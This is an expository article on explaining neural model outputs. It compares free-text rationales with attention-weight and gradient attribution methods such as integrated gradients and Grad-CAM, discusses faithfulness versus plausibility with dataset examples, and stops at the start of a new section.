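# Free-text rationales versus attention and gradient explanations of neural models

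## Two ways to explain a model's answer

Explainable AI is the study of how to show people why a machine-learning model gave a particular answer. It usually deals with neural models, or neural networks. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, defines a neural network as a function with many adjustable numbers, up to trillions, which training tunes until a measure of the network's error is small. An engineer who reads those numbers learns almost nothing about why the network gave a photograph a certain label, so researchers build explanations of individual answers. Some are scores that mark which parts of the input mattered, usually shown as colours over a picture or a text. Others are sentences that give reasons.

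A film still of a restaurant illustrates the difference. Three people sit at a table, a waitress has brought their food, and the man on the right points at the person on the left while looking at the waitress. The question is why he is pointing, and the answer is that he is telling her that the person on the left ordered the pancakes. *Natural Language Rationales with Full-Stack Visual Reasoning* (Marasović, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2020) includes this question and answer with a written rationale: she is delivering food to the table and does not know whose order is whose.

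Suppose a model has chosen that answer, and someone lays a heat map over the picture to explain the choice. The strongest colours might fall on the outstretched arm, the plates and the waitress's face. A reader learns roughly which regions the model's output depended on, and would notice if all the colour lay on a lamp in the background. But the map cannot show that the waitress does not know who ordered what. Marasović and colleagues describe this difficulty in terms of levels of understanding. A viewer has to recognise the waitress and the pancakes, then see how they are related (she is delivering, he is pointing), then work out why he is pointing. A heat map can mark the people and the plates, but not the purpose of the gesture, because no particular pixels depict it.

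The written rationale supplies that purpose, but it doesn't show whether the model used that information. Anyone who has eaten in a restaurant could write the sentence from the question and answer without seeing the picture. The scene comes from a dataset that *From Recognition to Cognition* (2018) introduced, with 290,000 questions about 110,000 film scenes. Paid crowd workers wrote the questions, answers and rationales, so a rationale in that dataset is a person's reason for thinking an answer true. The system that Marasović and colleagues built receives the correct answer and writes a justification for it, rather than choosing an answer itself. A good reason for an answer can be very different from the reason a model gave that answer, and much of the argument over explanations is about this difference.

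### Scores for parts of the input

An attribution score is a number that a method assigns to one part of the input to represent its contribution to the model's output. The parts can be pixels or regions of an image, or the tokens of a text, which are the words or fragments of words that a language model reads and predicts. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes the most common form for text as a list with one score per token. Colouring the tokens or pixels by their scores produces a heat map, which many papers call a saliency map.

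Attention weights are one of several sources for the scores. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced the transformer, the design that most language models use. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for every position in the text and updates each list by mixing in information from other positions. It compares a "query" from the position it is updating with a "key" from each position it may draw on. The better the match, the larger the attention weight, and the weights for any one update add up to one. The model then multiplies each position's contribution by its weight and adds up the results. For example, when updating the list for "it" in "The waitress put down the plate because it was hot", a model might give "plate" a weight of 0.6 and "waitress" a weight of 0.1, and spread the remainder over the other words.

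*Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) describes an attention weight as determining how much a source position contributes to the position that the model is updating. This describes one mixing step, but a transformer performs many, with several in parallel in each layer. A weight in one step therefore does not by itself show how much a source position contributes to the final answer.

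A gradient measures how fast a model's output changes when one part of the input changes slightly and everything else stays fixed. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied this to models that classify photographs. They computed the gradient of the model's score for a class, such as "dog", with respect to every pixel. A small change to a pixel with a large gradient would shift the score a lot, and they expected such pixels to lie on the object. The method needs only one backward pass through the network and no human labels beyond those used to train the model. Words can't be changed slightly as pixels can, but a language model first turns each token into a list of numbers, so a method can take the gradient with respect to those numbers or to numbers deeper inside the model.

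Attention weights and gradients come from the model's own computation, so no person or second model has to compose them. This is the main reason to trust them more than a free-text rationale, but whether that trust is justified depends on what they measure.

### Reasons in sentences

The word "rationale" has had two meanings in this field. One is the extractive rationale, a selection of words from the input. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) lists the properties that researchers want it to have. It should be short, and it should be enough to support the prediction without the rest of the text. Some researchers also want it to include all the evidence. For example, suppose a reviewer calls a film "extraordinarily horrendous" and then refuses to waste more words on it. The two quoted words are enough to show that the review is negative, but they are not all the evidence,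 because the refusal also shows it. Wiegreffe and Marasović prefer to call such selections "highlights", partly because "rationale" suggests a human-like intention.

A free-text rationale can use words that appear nowhere in the input, and it can explain an answer about a picture, which contains no words. Wiegreffe and Marasović give an example with two statements, one that a white race dog runs on the track and the other that a white race dog runs around his yard. The task is to decide how the statements relate, and the right answer is that they contradict each other. A highlight can do little more than mark "track" and "yard", and the reader has to work out why those two words clash. The free-text rationale gives the reason, which appears in neither statement: "A race track is not usually in someone's yard." *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (2022) describes free-text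 rationales in general as meant to fill the gaps in knowledge or common sense between the input and the answer.

A heat map is more like an extractive rationale than a free-text one, because heat maps and extractive rationales can only point to what is already in the input. Keeping only the highest-scoring tokens turns a heat map into a selection of input words.

Free-text rationales differ in who writes them and when. Some systems have a separate component that takes the model's answer and writes a justification for it, often after training on justifications written by people. A self-explanation is a rationale that a language model writes about its own answer. (A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token of a text; chat systems are language models further trained to follow instructions.) A chain of thought is the reasoning that a language model writes out before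 it answers. Some researchers, including Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) in *From Plausible to Actionable*, count chains of thought as self-explanations. Text written after the answer cannot have caused it, but a chain of thought can influence the answer because the model reads it when producing the answer, although nothing guarantees that it does.

### What makes an explanation good

The most important distinction is between faithfulness and plausibility. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing the explanation is to people. It criticizes many papers for conflating the two.

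An explanation can be convincing without accurately describing how a model reached its answer. Suppose a model sorts letters from family doctors into "urgent" and "routine". Nearly all the urgent letters in its training data came from one clinic, Northgate, and the model has come to rely almost entirely on the letterhead. Given a Northgate letter about a man who gets chest pain on the stairs, the model outputs "urgent". Its self-explanation is that chest pain on exertion can be a sign of heart disease, so the patient needs an appointment soon. Any doctor would agree with that, but it is false as an account of the model, because the output changes to "routine" when the same letter is typed on another clinic's paper. A printout of every multiplication the model performed on the letter would be completely faithful, but nobody could read it in a lifetime. A heat map that highlighted only the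 letterhead would be short, readable and faithful, but the staff might well dismiss it as a software fault because it looks nothing like a medical reason.

Jacovi and Goldberg write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case of all. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction of whether a defendant will offend again, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's actual reasoning. The judge cannot detect an unfaithful explanation by reading it more carefully, because anyone who could tell by inspection whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. For the same reason, Jacovi and Goldberg want human ratings, which measure plausibility, kept out of tests of faithfulness altogether.

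They also argue against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. Every readable explanation simplifies, so any method will misrepresent how the model reached its answer for some inputs. It is more useful to ask how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and inputs.

*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) defines a model as simulatable to the extent that an observer, either a person or another model, can predict its outputs. An explanation scores well if it improves those predictions. Someone who had seen the letterhead heat map could predict the sorting model's next output quite well, but someone who had read only the sentence about heart disease would expect "urgent" for every letter about chest pain and would often be wrong. The paper also points out two problems with this measure. The observer may guess the output from the input alone, as a nurse could with many letters,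 or the explanation may give the answer away.

Researchers disagree about what simulatability is evidence of. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) treat it as a measure of usefulness, which they contrast with faithfulness, a matter only of how well the explanation matches the model's decision process. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) also uses it to measure usefulness, but allows that it can be seen as a special case of faithfulness, with a person or a language model as the predictor. Both readings have some merit. Loopholes aside, an explanation with no connection to the model should not help anyone predict it, but people rarely want to predict a model for its own sake.

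Users usually want to get a task done, and an explanation's usefulness for that task needs its own measure. Sun calls this kind of usefulness utility, and Herrewijnen and colleagues call it actionability. The clinic's staff need to get sick patients seen quickly. An explanation is useful to them if they make better decisions with it than without it, for instance because they learn to overrule the model on letters from other clinics.

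An explanation can be useful without being faithful, as Jacovi and Goldberg show with a thought experiment. In it, a heat map marks random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users will find the maps that mark content words more convincing, so they will trust the model more when it is right and do better at their task, although the marked tokens had nothing to do with the model's decisions. Herrewijnen and colleagues, by contrast, hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different actions. Jacovi and Goldberg's users only have to decide when to accept an answer, and any signal that correlates with correctness is enough for that. The marked words would not help a developer repair the model or a patient contest a decision.

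### Where views divide

People who accept these definitions still disagree about what each kind of explanation can express. Marasović and colleagues argue that language can convey higher-level reasoning, which scores on pixels or words cannot convey well. They present rationales as a complement to attention and gradient explanations, not a replacement. One concern is that because rationales can express more, they can also misdescribe the model's reasoning in more ways.

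Researchers have argued longer and more bitterly over whether either kind of explanation is faithful. Jain and Wallace (2019) titled their paper *Attention is not Explanation*. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that the claim depends on how explanation is defined, and that a fair test must account for every part of the model. Researchers are similarly divided over self-explanations. Herrewijnen and colleagues call them highly plausible but questionably faithful, while *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) argues that they carry valuable information about how a model decides.

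The remaining disagreement is over whether explanations help people judge a model's answers or only make the answers easier to believe. Sun doubts that any single form of explanation is enough for every task, and people do want different things from explanations. A fact-checker wants to know whether a claim is true, while an engineer looking at the same output may want to know why the model got it wrong.

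## The case for language: reasons that are not in the input

Attribution methods give each input token a score, which Sun writes as (*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ) for a text of *n* tokens. These scores can't represent anything outside the input, such as a fact the model learned in training or a conclusion it drew on the way to its answer. Supporters of free-text rationales argue that for many questions, the reason for the answer is outside the input. Marasović and colleagues apply this argument to commonsense reasoning. They consider methods that only highlight the input unsuitable for it because the model has to infer the relevant information from an input that doesn't contain it.

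The argument doesn't cover every task. If a model reports a train in a photograph, a heat map is a sensible way to check whether it relied on the train or on the station sign.

### Reasons that nobody can highlight

Two datasets supply most of the examples. One is VCR (visual commonsense reasoning), the collection of film scenes that includes the restaurant picture. *From Recognition to Cognition* classifies 38% of its questions as "why" or "how" questions, and 13% as questions about time, such as what might happen next. The other is e-SNLI, which Camburu and colleagues published in 2018. It contains pairs of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. Each pair is labelled "entailment" if the premise shows the hypothesis to be true, "contradiction" if it rules the hypothesis out, and "neutral" if it does neither. Crowd workers wrote a sentence or two explaining each label. A later dataset, E-SNLI-VE,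 replaces the premise with a photograph.

Intentions are the clearest case of reasons that are not in the input. The restaurant picture can't show what the man means by pointing, or that the waitress will serve the pancakes next. If he were instead pointing because he thought the other customer had stolen his wallet, a heat map for that answer might highlight the same arm, face and waitress, even though the two written reasons would have almost nothing in common.

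Some measurements support the idea that intentions are hard to locate in a picture. In *MMCOMET*, Kim, Cabral and colleagues (2026) matched photographs to about a million everyday facts and used published ratings on a five-point scale to score how concrete each fact's wording was. Facts about where things are found averaged 4.15, facts about people's intentions 3.40, and facts about how people react to events 2.95. However, for 92% of a sample of intention phrases, annotators judged at least five of the top seven images to be a full or partial match. So a whole picture can suggest an intention even if no part of it depicts one.

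Background knowledge is often missing from the input because people leave out what everybody knows. One E-SNLI-VE photograph shows a woman talking on a mobile phone, and the hypothesis is that a woman is texting. The label is "contradiction", and the human rationale is that the person is either texting or talking. A heat map could mark the phone and the word "texting", but the reader would have to supply the fact that people don't normally talk and text on one phone at the same time.

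Relations between objects are a weaker case for language, because it is possible to mark the place where a relation holds. Highlighting the objects alone can miss the relation. One VCR question asks what would happen if a certain person stood up. The human rationale explains that the person would knock over the table because they are sitting underneath it. Highlighting on the person and the table would look much the same if the person were sitting beside the table and could stand up safely. *VIGOR* (Chen, Li and Peng, 2026) pairs 3,011 visual concepts with the image regions that support them, and for relations it sometimes marks the area covering both objects and the space between them. Its filter removed "important" and "happy" because neither has a region to mark. For text, scores for pairs of tokens can show that two words mattered jointly, but they also cover only what is in the input.

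In the last case, the reason is that the premise lacks some information. An e-SNLI record that Code Climate reproduces has a hypothesis about cracks in the ceiling of a church. One worker explained that there is no indication of cracks, and another that not all churches have them. An attention or gradient method can give "cracks" in the hypothesis a high score, but the premise contains no word the method could score to show that it doesn't mention cracks.

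These are all reasons why an answer is true. They count against heat maps as explanations of a model only if the model makes the same inferences, and a model can get the right answer without them. *From Recognition to Cognition* tested this indirectly in 2018 by giving models a question and its correct answer and asking them to pick the right rationale out of four. A language model that never saw the image was right 64.5% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the paper's own system, which did see it, and 93% for people. The same language model scored close to chance (26.2%) when it saw the rationales without the question and answer, so it was matching the rationales to that text. A heat map that left the picture blank and coloured some words of the question would describe such a model fairly, but a sentence about the man's intentions would overstate its reasoning.

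### Answer first or reason first

Whether a rationale has anything to do with the model's answer depends partly on how the system produces the two. Write *x* for the input, *y* for the answer and *z* for the rationale, and read *p*(*y* | *x*) as the probability of the answer given the input. Sun distinguishes three arrangements. In the first, predict-then-explain, the system draws an answer and then a rationale for it:

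*y* ~ *p*(*y* | *x*), then *z* ~ *p*(*z* | *x*, *y*)

If one model predicts and a separate model explains, the explainer has no information about the predictor except its answer. The model from the previous section that sorts doctors' letters labels a letter "urgent" because of the clinic's letterhead. A separate explainer receives the letter and the word "urgent", and writes that chest pain can be a sign of heart disease. If we replaced the sorting model with one that relies on symptoms and also outputs "urgent", the explainer would receive the same input and give the same explanation, which can't be correct for both models. Marasović and colleagues single out this arrangement as the one that future systems should avoid.

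Explain-then-predict reverses the order:

*z* ~ *p*(*z* | *x*), then *y* ~ *p*(*y* | *x*, *z*)

In explain-then-predict, the answer can depend on the rationale. Marasović and colleagues expected this order to suit commonsense questions especially well, because one model makes the unstated information explicit and passes it to the model that answers. The user then knows what the answer is supposed to rest on. This can fail in two ways. The answering model still has the input *x* and may ignore the rationale *z* altogether. Or the rationale may already contain the answer, in which case the system chose the answer while writing the rationale, and that choice is unexplained. Marasović and colleagues mention a version of this second worry, that explain-then-predict can end up resembling an explanation written after the fact.

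A helpful rationale is hard to tell from one that gives the answer away. In *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions*, Liang, Rippe and colleagues (2026) gave two vision-language models (language models that also accept images) the human rationales from A-OKVQA, a set of picture questions that need outside knowledge. One picture shows a cake with the number 30 on it, and the viewer has to know that numbers on cakes are usually ages. Given the human rationales, both models answered almost every question correctly. Either the rationales supplied exactly the knowledge the models lacked, or they all but stated the answer.

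The third arrangement is a single model that produces both:

(*z*, *y*) ~ *p*(*z*, *y* | *x*)

This joint distribution can be factored in either order, as *p*(*y* | *x*) *p*(*z* | *x*, *y*) or as *p*(*z* | *x*) *p*(*y* | *x*, *z*). But a language model writes one token at a time, so either the answer or the reason comes first, and the model conditions on it when writing the other. The distinctive feature of joint generation is that the same weights produce both. Sun notes that this coupling can make the answer and the reason more consistent with each other. It doesn't guarantee that they have a common cause inside the model. A chain of thought has the same formula as explain-then-predict, with one model doing both steps.

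With current models, the prompt determines whether the explanation comes before or after the label. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) uses both orders for questions about whether a photograph supports a statement. In one, the model gives only the label, and a second prompt asks it to explain the label, mentioning only objects that were relevant to the decision. In the other, the model explains first, and the explanation remains in its context when it gives the label.

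Liang and colleagues tested whether it matters if a model gives its rationale before or after its answer, keeping the rest of the prompt the same. On E-SNLI-VE they scored two models with 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) by F1, which combines how many cases of a label a model finds with how often it is right when it assigns that label. The order made almost no difference to Qwen2.5-VL on entailments, but on contradictions it scored 79.2 with the rationale first and 52.1 with the answer first. LLaVA-1.5 did better on contradictions with the answer first, scoring 75.6 against 62.4. On the hard A-OKVQA questions, Qwen2.5-VL got 80.0% right with the rationale first and 75.7% with the answer first, a difference of only three answers out of 70.

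They also counted how often the two orders led to the same answer. In their view, an explanation that reflects the model's reasoning should leave the answer the same whether it comes before or after, so disagreement is a bad sign. That seems doubtful, because if writing the rationale first improves a model's reasoning, its answers ought to change. Qwen2.5-VL's two orders agreed on only 58% of contradictions, and since the rationale-first answers were much better, the rationale probably helped. High agreement can also be worthless. In one matching task, LLaVA's two orders agreed 98.7% of the time and were right 0.8% of the time, because the model nearly always chose the first image.

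After Liang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL on examples with explanations in both orders, its contradiction scores were 87.4 with the rationale first and 88.4 with the answer first, and the two orders agreed 93.5% of the time. The trained model no longer needed to write a reason in order to find the answer. Checking whether its reasons describe how it found the answer requires separate tests of faithfulness.

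### The 2020 study of rationales for pictures

Marasović and colleagues were the first to have a model write rationales for VCR, where earlier systems had only chosen them from a list. They adopted a modest definition of the task, which is to explain a model's behaviour as if a human had behaved that way. They started with the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. GPT-2 can't process images, so they gave it the output of three vision systems. An object detector listed objects such as cups and chairs. A situation recogniser named the main activity and filled in its roles, for example dining, with people as the diners and a restaurant as the place. VisualCOMET predicted what had happened before the scene, what would happen after it and what the people intended.

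The researchers supplied each kind of information either as words or as lists of numbers taken from inside the vision system. They trained the six resulting visual variants separately and compared them with a GPT-2 that received only the text.

The human rationales in the three datasets come from different sources. The crowd workers who wrote VCR's questions also wrote its rationales. VQA-E has simpler questions, such as whether a train is on a track, and an automatic procedure extracted its rationales from image captions. E-SNLI-VE pairs e-SNLI's explanations with the photographs that the original premises described. Marasović and colleagues left out its neutral cases because too many were mislabeled.

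The researchers evaluated rationales for 244 examples from VCR and 250 from each of the other two datasets. Three crowd workers judged whether each rationale supported the answer in the context of the image, choosing from "yes", "weak yes", "weak no" and "no", which the researchers merged into yes and no. The workers also judged whether the rationale mentioned anything unrelated to the image. The fidelity score is the share of judgements that found no unrelated content. It measures fidelity to the image, not faithfulness to a model. The table gives support and fidelity as percentages. "Best visual" is the variant with the most support on each dataset, and its fidelity score is for the same variant.

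| Dataset | Supports answer: text-only | Best visual | Human | Fidelity: text-only | Best visual | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCR | 53.1 | 60.9 | 87.2 | 61.1 | 70.2 | 91.7 |
| VQA-E | 47.2 | 63.3 | 66.5 | 52.4 | 71.5 | 89.2 |
| E-SNLI-VE, contradiction | 46.9 | 61.0 | 80.8 | 44.7 | 61.9 | 68.2 |
| E-SNLI-VE, entailment | 46.8 | 38.1 | 77.0 | 74.3 | 72.9 | 88.5 |

Visual information helped on VCR, VQA-E and contradictions, and the most helpful kind varied roughly as the argument about unstated reasons would predict. On VCR, which has questions about motives, the best variant used VisualCOMET's guesses about intentions and events. On VQA-E it used the roles in the main activity, and on contradictions it used plain objects. Adding visual information did not always help. On VCR, numerical descriptions of the objects lowered support to 47.4%, below that of the model without visual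 input.

On VQA-E, the best model came within about three points of the human rationales, but that standard was low, since only 66.5% of judgements found that the human rationales supported the answer. The 26-point gap on VCR is a better indication of what GPT-2 could do with questions that need inference.

On entailments, every visual variant did worse than the text-only model, probably because of how the dataset was made. In one example, the hypothesis is that a dog plays with a tennis ball. The original premise described a brown dog jumping after a tennis ball, and the human rationale is that jumping is how he plays. E-SNLI-VE replaces the written premise with a photograph, so a model has to learn to write a rationale about "jumping" without having read the word. Marasović and colleagues concluded that the data had a problem and focused on the contradictions.

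Marasović and colleagues also had workers judge the rationales without seeing the image. When the image was shown, the share of judgements that found the text-only model's rationales supported the answer fell from 70.6% to 53.1% on VCR, and from 74.5% to 46.9% on contradictions. For human rationales on VCR, it fell only from 90.7% to 87.2%. Marasović and colleagues took the drop as good news about the datasets, since it meant that a model couldn't write acceptable rationales from verbal cues alone. The result is less reassuring about rationales, because until people could check the image, they mostly accepted reasons written by a model that had no access to it.

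In one VCR variant, the model received VisualCOMET's output as numbers. Support rose by 6.7 points over the text-only model among workers who could see the image, and by 10.5 points among those who couldn't. Part of the benefit may therefore have come from better general knowledge of how people behave rather than a better grasp of the particular scene. Still, rationales with higher fidelity tended to have more support, and on VCR the correlation was between 0.62 and 0.78 depending on the variant.

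The study has large gaps as evidence in the argument over explanations. The system was given the correct answer, so its rationales had no model decision to explain. The workers rated plausibility, and a rationale could get full marks without being faithful to anything. Nobody in the study saw a heat map. The claim that language conveys what highlights cannot rests on the pancake example and on reasoning about the two formats. The experiment shows only that a 2020 model could write some of the sentences the argument calls for. Marasović and colleagues were fairly open about these limits, presenting their work as a step towards systems that also make the prediction and warning that rationales can persuade people that a model is reliable when it isn't.

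### What later models write

Models no longer need a separate object detector to write about a picture, and they are much better at the underlying tasks. In *Probing Vision-Language Understanding through the Visual Entailment Task*, Pitta, Kouwenhoven and Verhoef (2025) tested the 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 Vision on E-SNLI-VE. Without extra training, it chose the right label 41% of the time, and its explanations did not always match its labels. Shown a woman with a stick and the hypothesis that a woman is carrying a stick, it chose "contradiction" but explained that the image confirmed she was carrying one. After training on the dataset, its accuracy rose to 83.3%, and its explanations scored 89.2 on BERTScore, an automatic measure of how similar two texts are in meaning.

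That last number may not indicate near-human quality, because Pitta and colleagues found comparable scores when they limited the model's visual information by cropping images at random or replacing them with black rectangles. An explanation can evidently resemble a human one even when the model has little visual information. Marasović and colleagues had avoided similarity measures for the related reason that two good rationales for the same answer may share little wording.

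VCR remains hard for mid-sized models when they must choose the right rationale from the question and image without being told the answer. In tests by Kim and colleagues, Qwen3-VL scored 65.3% with 8 billion parameters and 72.1% with 32 billion, while InternVL3 scored 73.8% with 38 billion. People scored 93% in the original test, but they were told the answer, so their score isn't directly comparable. Giving InternVL3 everyday facts with matching photographs raised its score to 75.3%. Facts in text alone slightly lowered the scores of both Qwen models, presumably because many of the facts were irrelevant to the scene.

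A model has more freedom when it writes a rationale than when it chooses one, as those tests require, and some tasks require it to go far beyond the picture. *Multimodal UNcommonsense* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) pairs ordinary photographs with surprising outcomes and collects explanations of how one could lead to the other. One photograph shows a blue backpack on a bench, and the outcome is that the owner was arrested. A human explanation is that somebody hid drugs in the bag while the owner was in the restroom. GPT-4o rated model-written explanations as more specific than those of the 26 graduate students who took part, with averages of 3.46 and 2.29 on a five-point scale.

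The story about the drugs shows language at its most expressive, but it also shows the drawback. Nothing in the photograph could confirm or refute the story, and a dozen others would fit equally well. Specific details make a story sound better informed without making it any more likely to be true. This does no harm in a task that calls for invention, but when a rationale is meant to justify an answer about a real scene, the same freedom allows a model to invent its evidence.

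*Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that is asked what time of day a photograph shows and wrongly answers "noon". Its explanation mentions a clock on a building and shadows that suggest the sun is at its highest. The model invented the shadows, and although the clock is real and would have settled the question, the explanation never gives the time on it. The explanation scored 0.88 out of 1 on a standard automatic measure of whether a text agrees with common sense.

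He and colleagues built a score that checks explanations against the image. A language model turns each explanation into yes-or-no questions about visible details, a vision-language model answers them from the picture, and the score is the share of "yes" answers. The explanation about noon gets 0.50. They then compared the explanations that GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA gave for right and wrong answers to A-OKVQA questions. On average, the common-sense score was only 0.03 higher for right answers, so the models justified wrong answers about as sensibly as right ones. The image-based score differed by 0.12, and a third score, for how well the explanation favoured the chosen answer over the alternatives, differed by 0.26, although that advantage vanished on questions that blind and low-vision people had asked about their own photographs.

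A rationale's details may also be correct while the model's internal evidence for them lies elsewhere in the image. Chen and colleagues tested for this in 26 vision-language models with up to 38 billion parameters. For each concept, such as "traffic lights", they used the model's internals to identify the parts of the image it seemed to draw on, then compared these with the region that shows the concept. The best model pointed to the right region 38.7% of the time, compared with 5.7% for random pointing. These are open models, and GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the strongest systems of late 2026 may well do better on all of these tests. The pointing result also assumes, as attention and gradient explanations do, that a model's evidence can be read correctly from its internal numbers.

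## The case for attention and gradients: scores computed from the model

A written rationale can contain invented evidence, like the shadows in the explanation about noon. Supporters of attention and gradient explanations prefer to calculate scores from the network's weights, which are set in training, and its activations, which are the values its layers produce for a particular input. This calculation does not favour cues that sound respectable, so in the model that sorts doctors' letters, the letterhead ought to get a high score even though nobody would offer it as a reason.

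Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, found a cue of this sort in a model that predicts what type of answer a question calls for. Most of the high-scoring words made sense, such as "how many" for questions about numbers. But in a question about whether Charles Oakley played more minutes than Robert Parish, "charles" counted towards the prediction that the answer was yes or no. People asked to explain that prediction wouldn't mention the name Charles, so a system trained on human explanations probably wouldn't either.

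Scores also work for models that produce no language. The same paper examined a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a given protein. Several atoms in one molecule received identical scores although they had different neighbours, which made no chemical sense. The cause was a flaw in the network's design that kept it from fully combining information about atoms with information about their bonds. Computing the scores required only the network and the molecule, while a free-text rationale would have required building a second model and finding chemists to write explanations to train it on.

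Scores computed from the model can still be inaccurate. Sun reports that gradient-based methods were poor at indicating which of the supplied passages a language model had used for its answer. The argument for these scores is that errors in a calculation are easier to find and fix than errors in a free-text rationale, but whether that is true depends on the calculation.

### How the scores are calculated

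A transformer computes attention weights every time it runs, so an explanation can simply read them off. Take "it" in "The waitress put down the plate because it was hot" again. The query *q* for "it" and the key *kⱼ* for each position *j* are lists of *d* numbers. To compare them, the model multiplies them number by number, adds up the products and divides by √*d* to keep the results from growing with the length of the lists:

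*sⱼ* = *q* · *kⱼ* / √*d*

A function called softmax then turns these match scores into the attention weights, and the model mixes the positions' contributions *vⱼ* in those proportions:

*wⱼ* = exp(*sⱼ*) / Σₖ exp(*sₖ*)

output = Σⱼ *wⱼ* *vⱼ*

If we ignore the other words, match scores of 2 for "plate", 1 for "waitress" and 0 for "because" give weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. To explain a whole answer, researchers often take the weights at the position where the model produces the answer and average them over the parallel mixing steps. Sundararajan and colleagues objected in 2017 that attention is only one of the ways a word can influence the output, and researchers still dispute how much that matters.

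A gradient covers every route from input to output, because it measures how the final output responds to changes in the input. A formula that values flats at €3,000 per square metre plus €5,000 for each balcony is a simple model without layers. Its gradient for floor area is 3,000, and multiplying that by the area of a 60-square-metre flat gives €180,000, which is exactly what the area adds to the price. This works because the gradient is the same for every flat. In a neural network the gradient varies with the input, so the gradient at one input describes only the effect of small changes to that input.

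A plain gradient can miss an input's importance when the output has levelled off, which is known as saturation. The function *f*(*x*) = min(*x*, 1) rises with *x* until it reaches 1 and then stays there. At *x* = 2 its gradient is 0, since moving *x* slightly in either direction leaves the output at 1. Yet *x* is the only input, and raising it from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1. The letter-sorting model's output for "urgent" might likewise have levelled off, so that no slight change to the letterhead would move it. A plain gradient would then give the letterhead a score near zero even though the letterhead had determined the output.

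Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients to solve this problem. The method needs a baseline *x*′, which is an input that stands for the absence of information, such as a black picture or, for text, lists of zeros in place of the tokens. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input, averages the gradients along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance travelled:

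score*ᵢ* = (*xᵢ* − *x*′*ᵢ*) × ∫₀¹ ∂*F*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′)) / ∂*xᵢ* dα

Here *F* is the model's output and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. For min(*x*, 1) with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half. The integral is therefore ½, and the score is 2 × ½ = 1, the same as the change in the output. For practically any neural network, the scores of all the inputs likewise add up to the change in the output, *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*′). Programs approximate the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points, which is usually enough to get within 5%.

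Because the scores can be added, people can calculate how much each group of inputs contributed. In one molecule, bonded pairs of atoms contributed 46% of the network's score, and all other pairs contributed −3%.

Sundararajan and colleagues defended their formula with axioms rather than experiments, because when an explanation looks wrong, it is hard to tell by experiment whether the method or the model is at fault. One axiom is that if the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and give different outputs, that feature must get a nonzero score. The plain gradient of min(*x*, 1) fails this test. Another is that two networks that give the same output for every input must get the same scores, however their layers are built. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) confirms that several combinations of axioms lead to integrated gradients, but points out that each combination fixes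 in advance the kind of method to consider and the path to take from the baseline.

Those choices affect the result. With a black baseline, a black pixel always scores zero because it doesn't differ from the baseline, even if the model relies on a black mark. The choice of method also matters. For the function min(*x*₁, *x*₂), with a baseline of zero and inputs of 1 and 3, integrated gradients give *x*₁ all the credit because the smaller input determines the output. A method based on Shapley values, which averages over every order in which the inputs could be switched on, gives each input ½. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one of these answers is somewhat subjective.

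Another weakness of gradients at single pixels is that, in a photograph of a cat and a dog, the maps for "cat" and "dog" can look almost the same. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) avoided this in *Grad-CAM* by taking the gradients deeper inside the network. Their method is for convolutional networks, whose layers produce feature maps, each a grid of numbers that records where in the picture the network has detected some pattern. In the last convolutional layer the grids are coarse, with 14 by 14 cells in two of the networks they used, but the patterns are closer to recognisable things such as parts of an animal.

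Grad-CAM first works out how much each feature map matters for the chosen class. It computes the gradient of the class score *y* with respect to every cell of feature map *Aₖ* and averages over the map's *Z* cells:

*gₖ* = (1/*Z*) Σᵢⱼ ∂*y* / ∂*Aₖ*(*i*, *j*)

Then it adds up the feature maps, each multiplied by its weight *gₖ*, and replaces negative results with zero:

*L*(*i*, *j*) = max(0, Σₖ *gₖ* *Aₖ*(*i*, *j*))

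Suppose one feature map responds to stripes and has a weight of 0.5 for "cat", while another responds to floppy ears and has a weight of −0.2. A cell with values of 0.8 for stripes and 0.1 for ears gets 0.38. A cell with no stripes and 0.9 for ears gets −0.18, which is set to 0. The grid is then enlarged to the size of the photograph, giving a heat map that covers the cat and leaves out the dog.

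The network needs no retraining, and the user can request a map for any answer, including one the model did not choose. Selvaraju and colleagues tried this on a model that answers questions about images, using a photo of a red fire hydrant with a yellow cap. The map for the answer "red" covered the lower part of the hydrant, the map for "yellow" covered the cap, and the map for "yellow and red" covered the whole hydrant.

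### Shortcuts that heat maps exposed and missed

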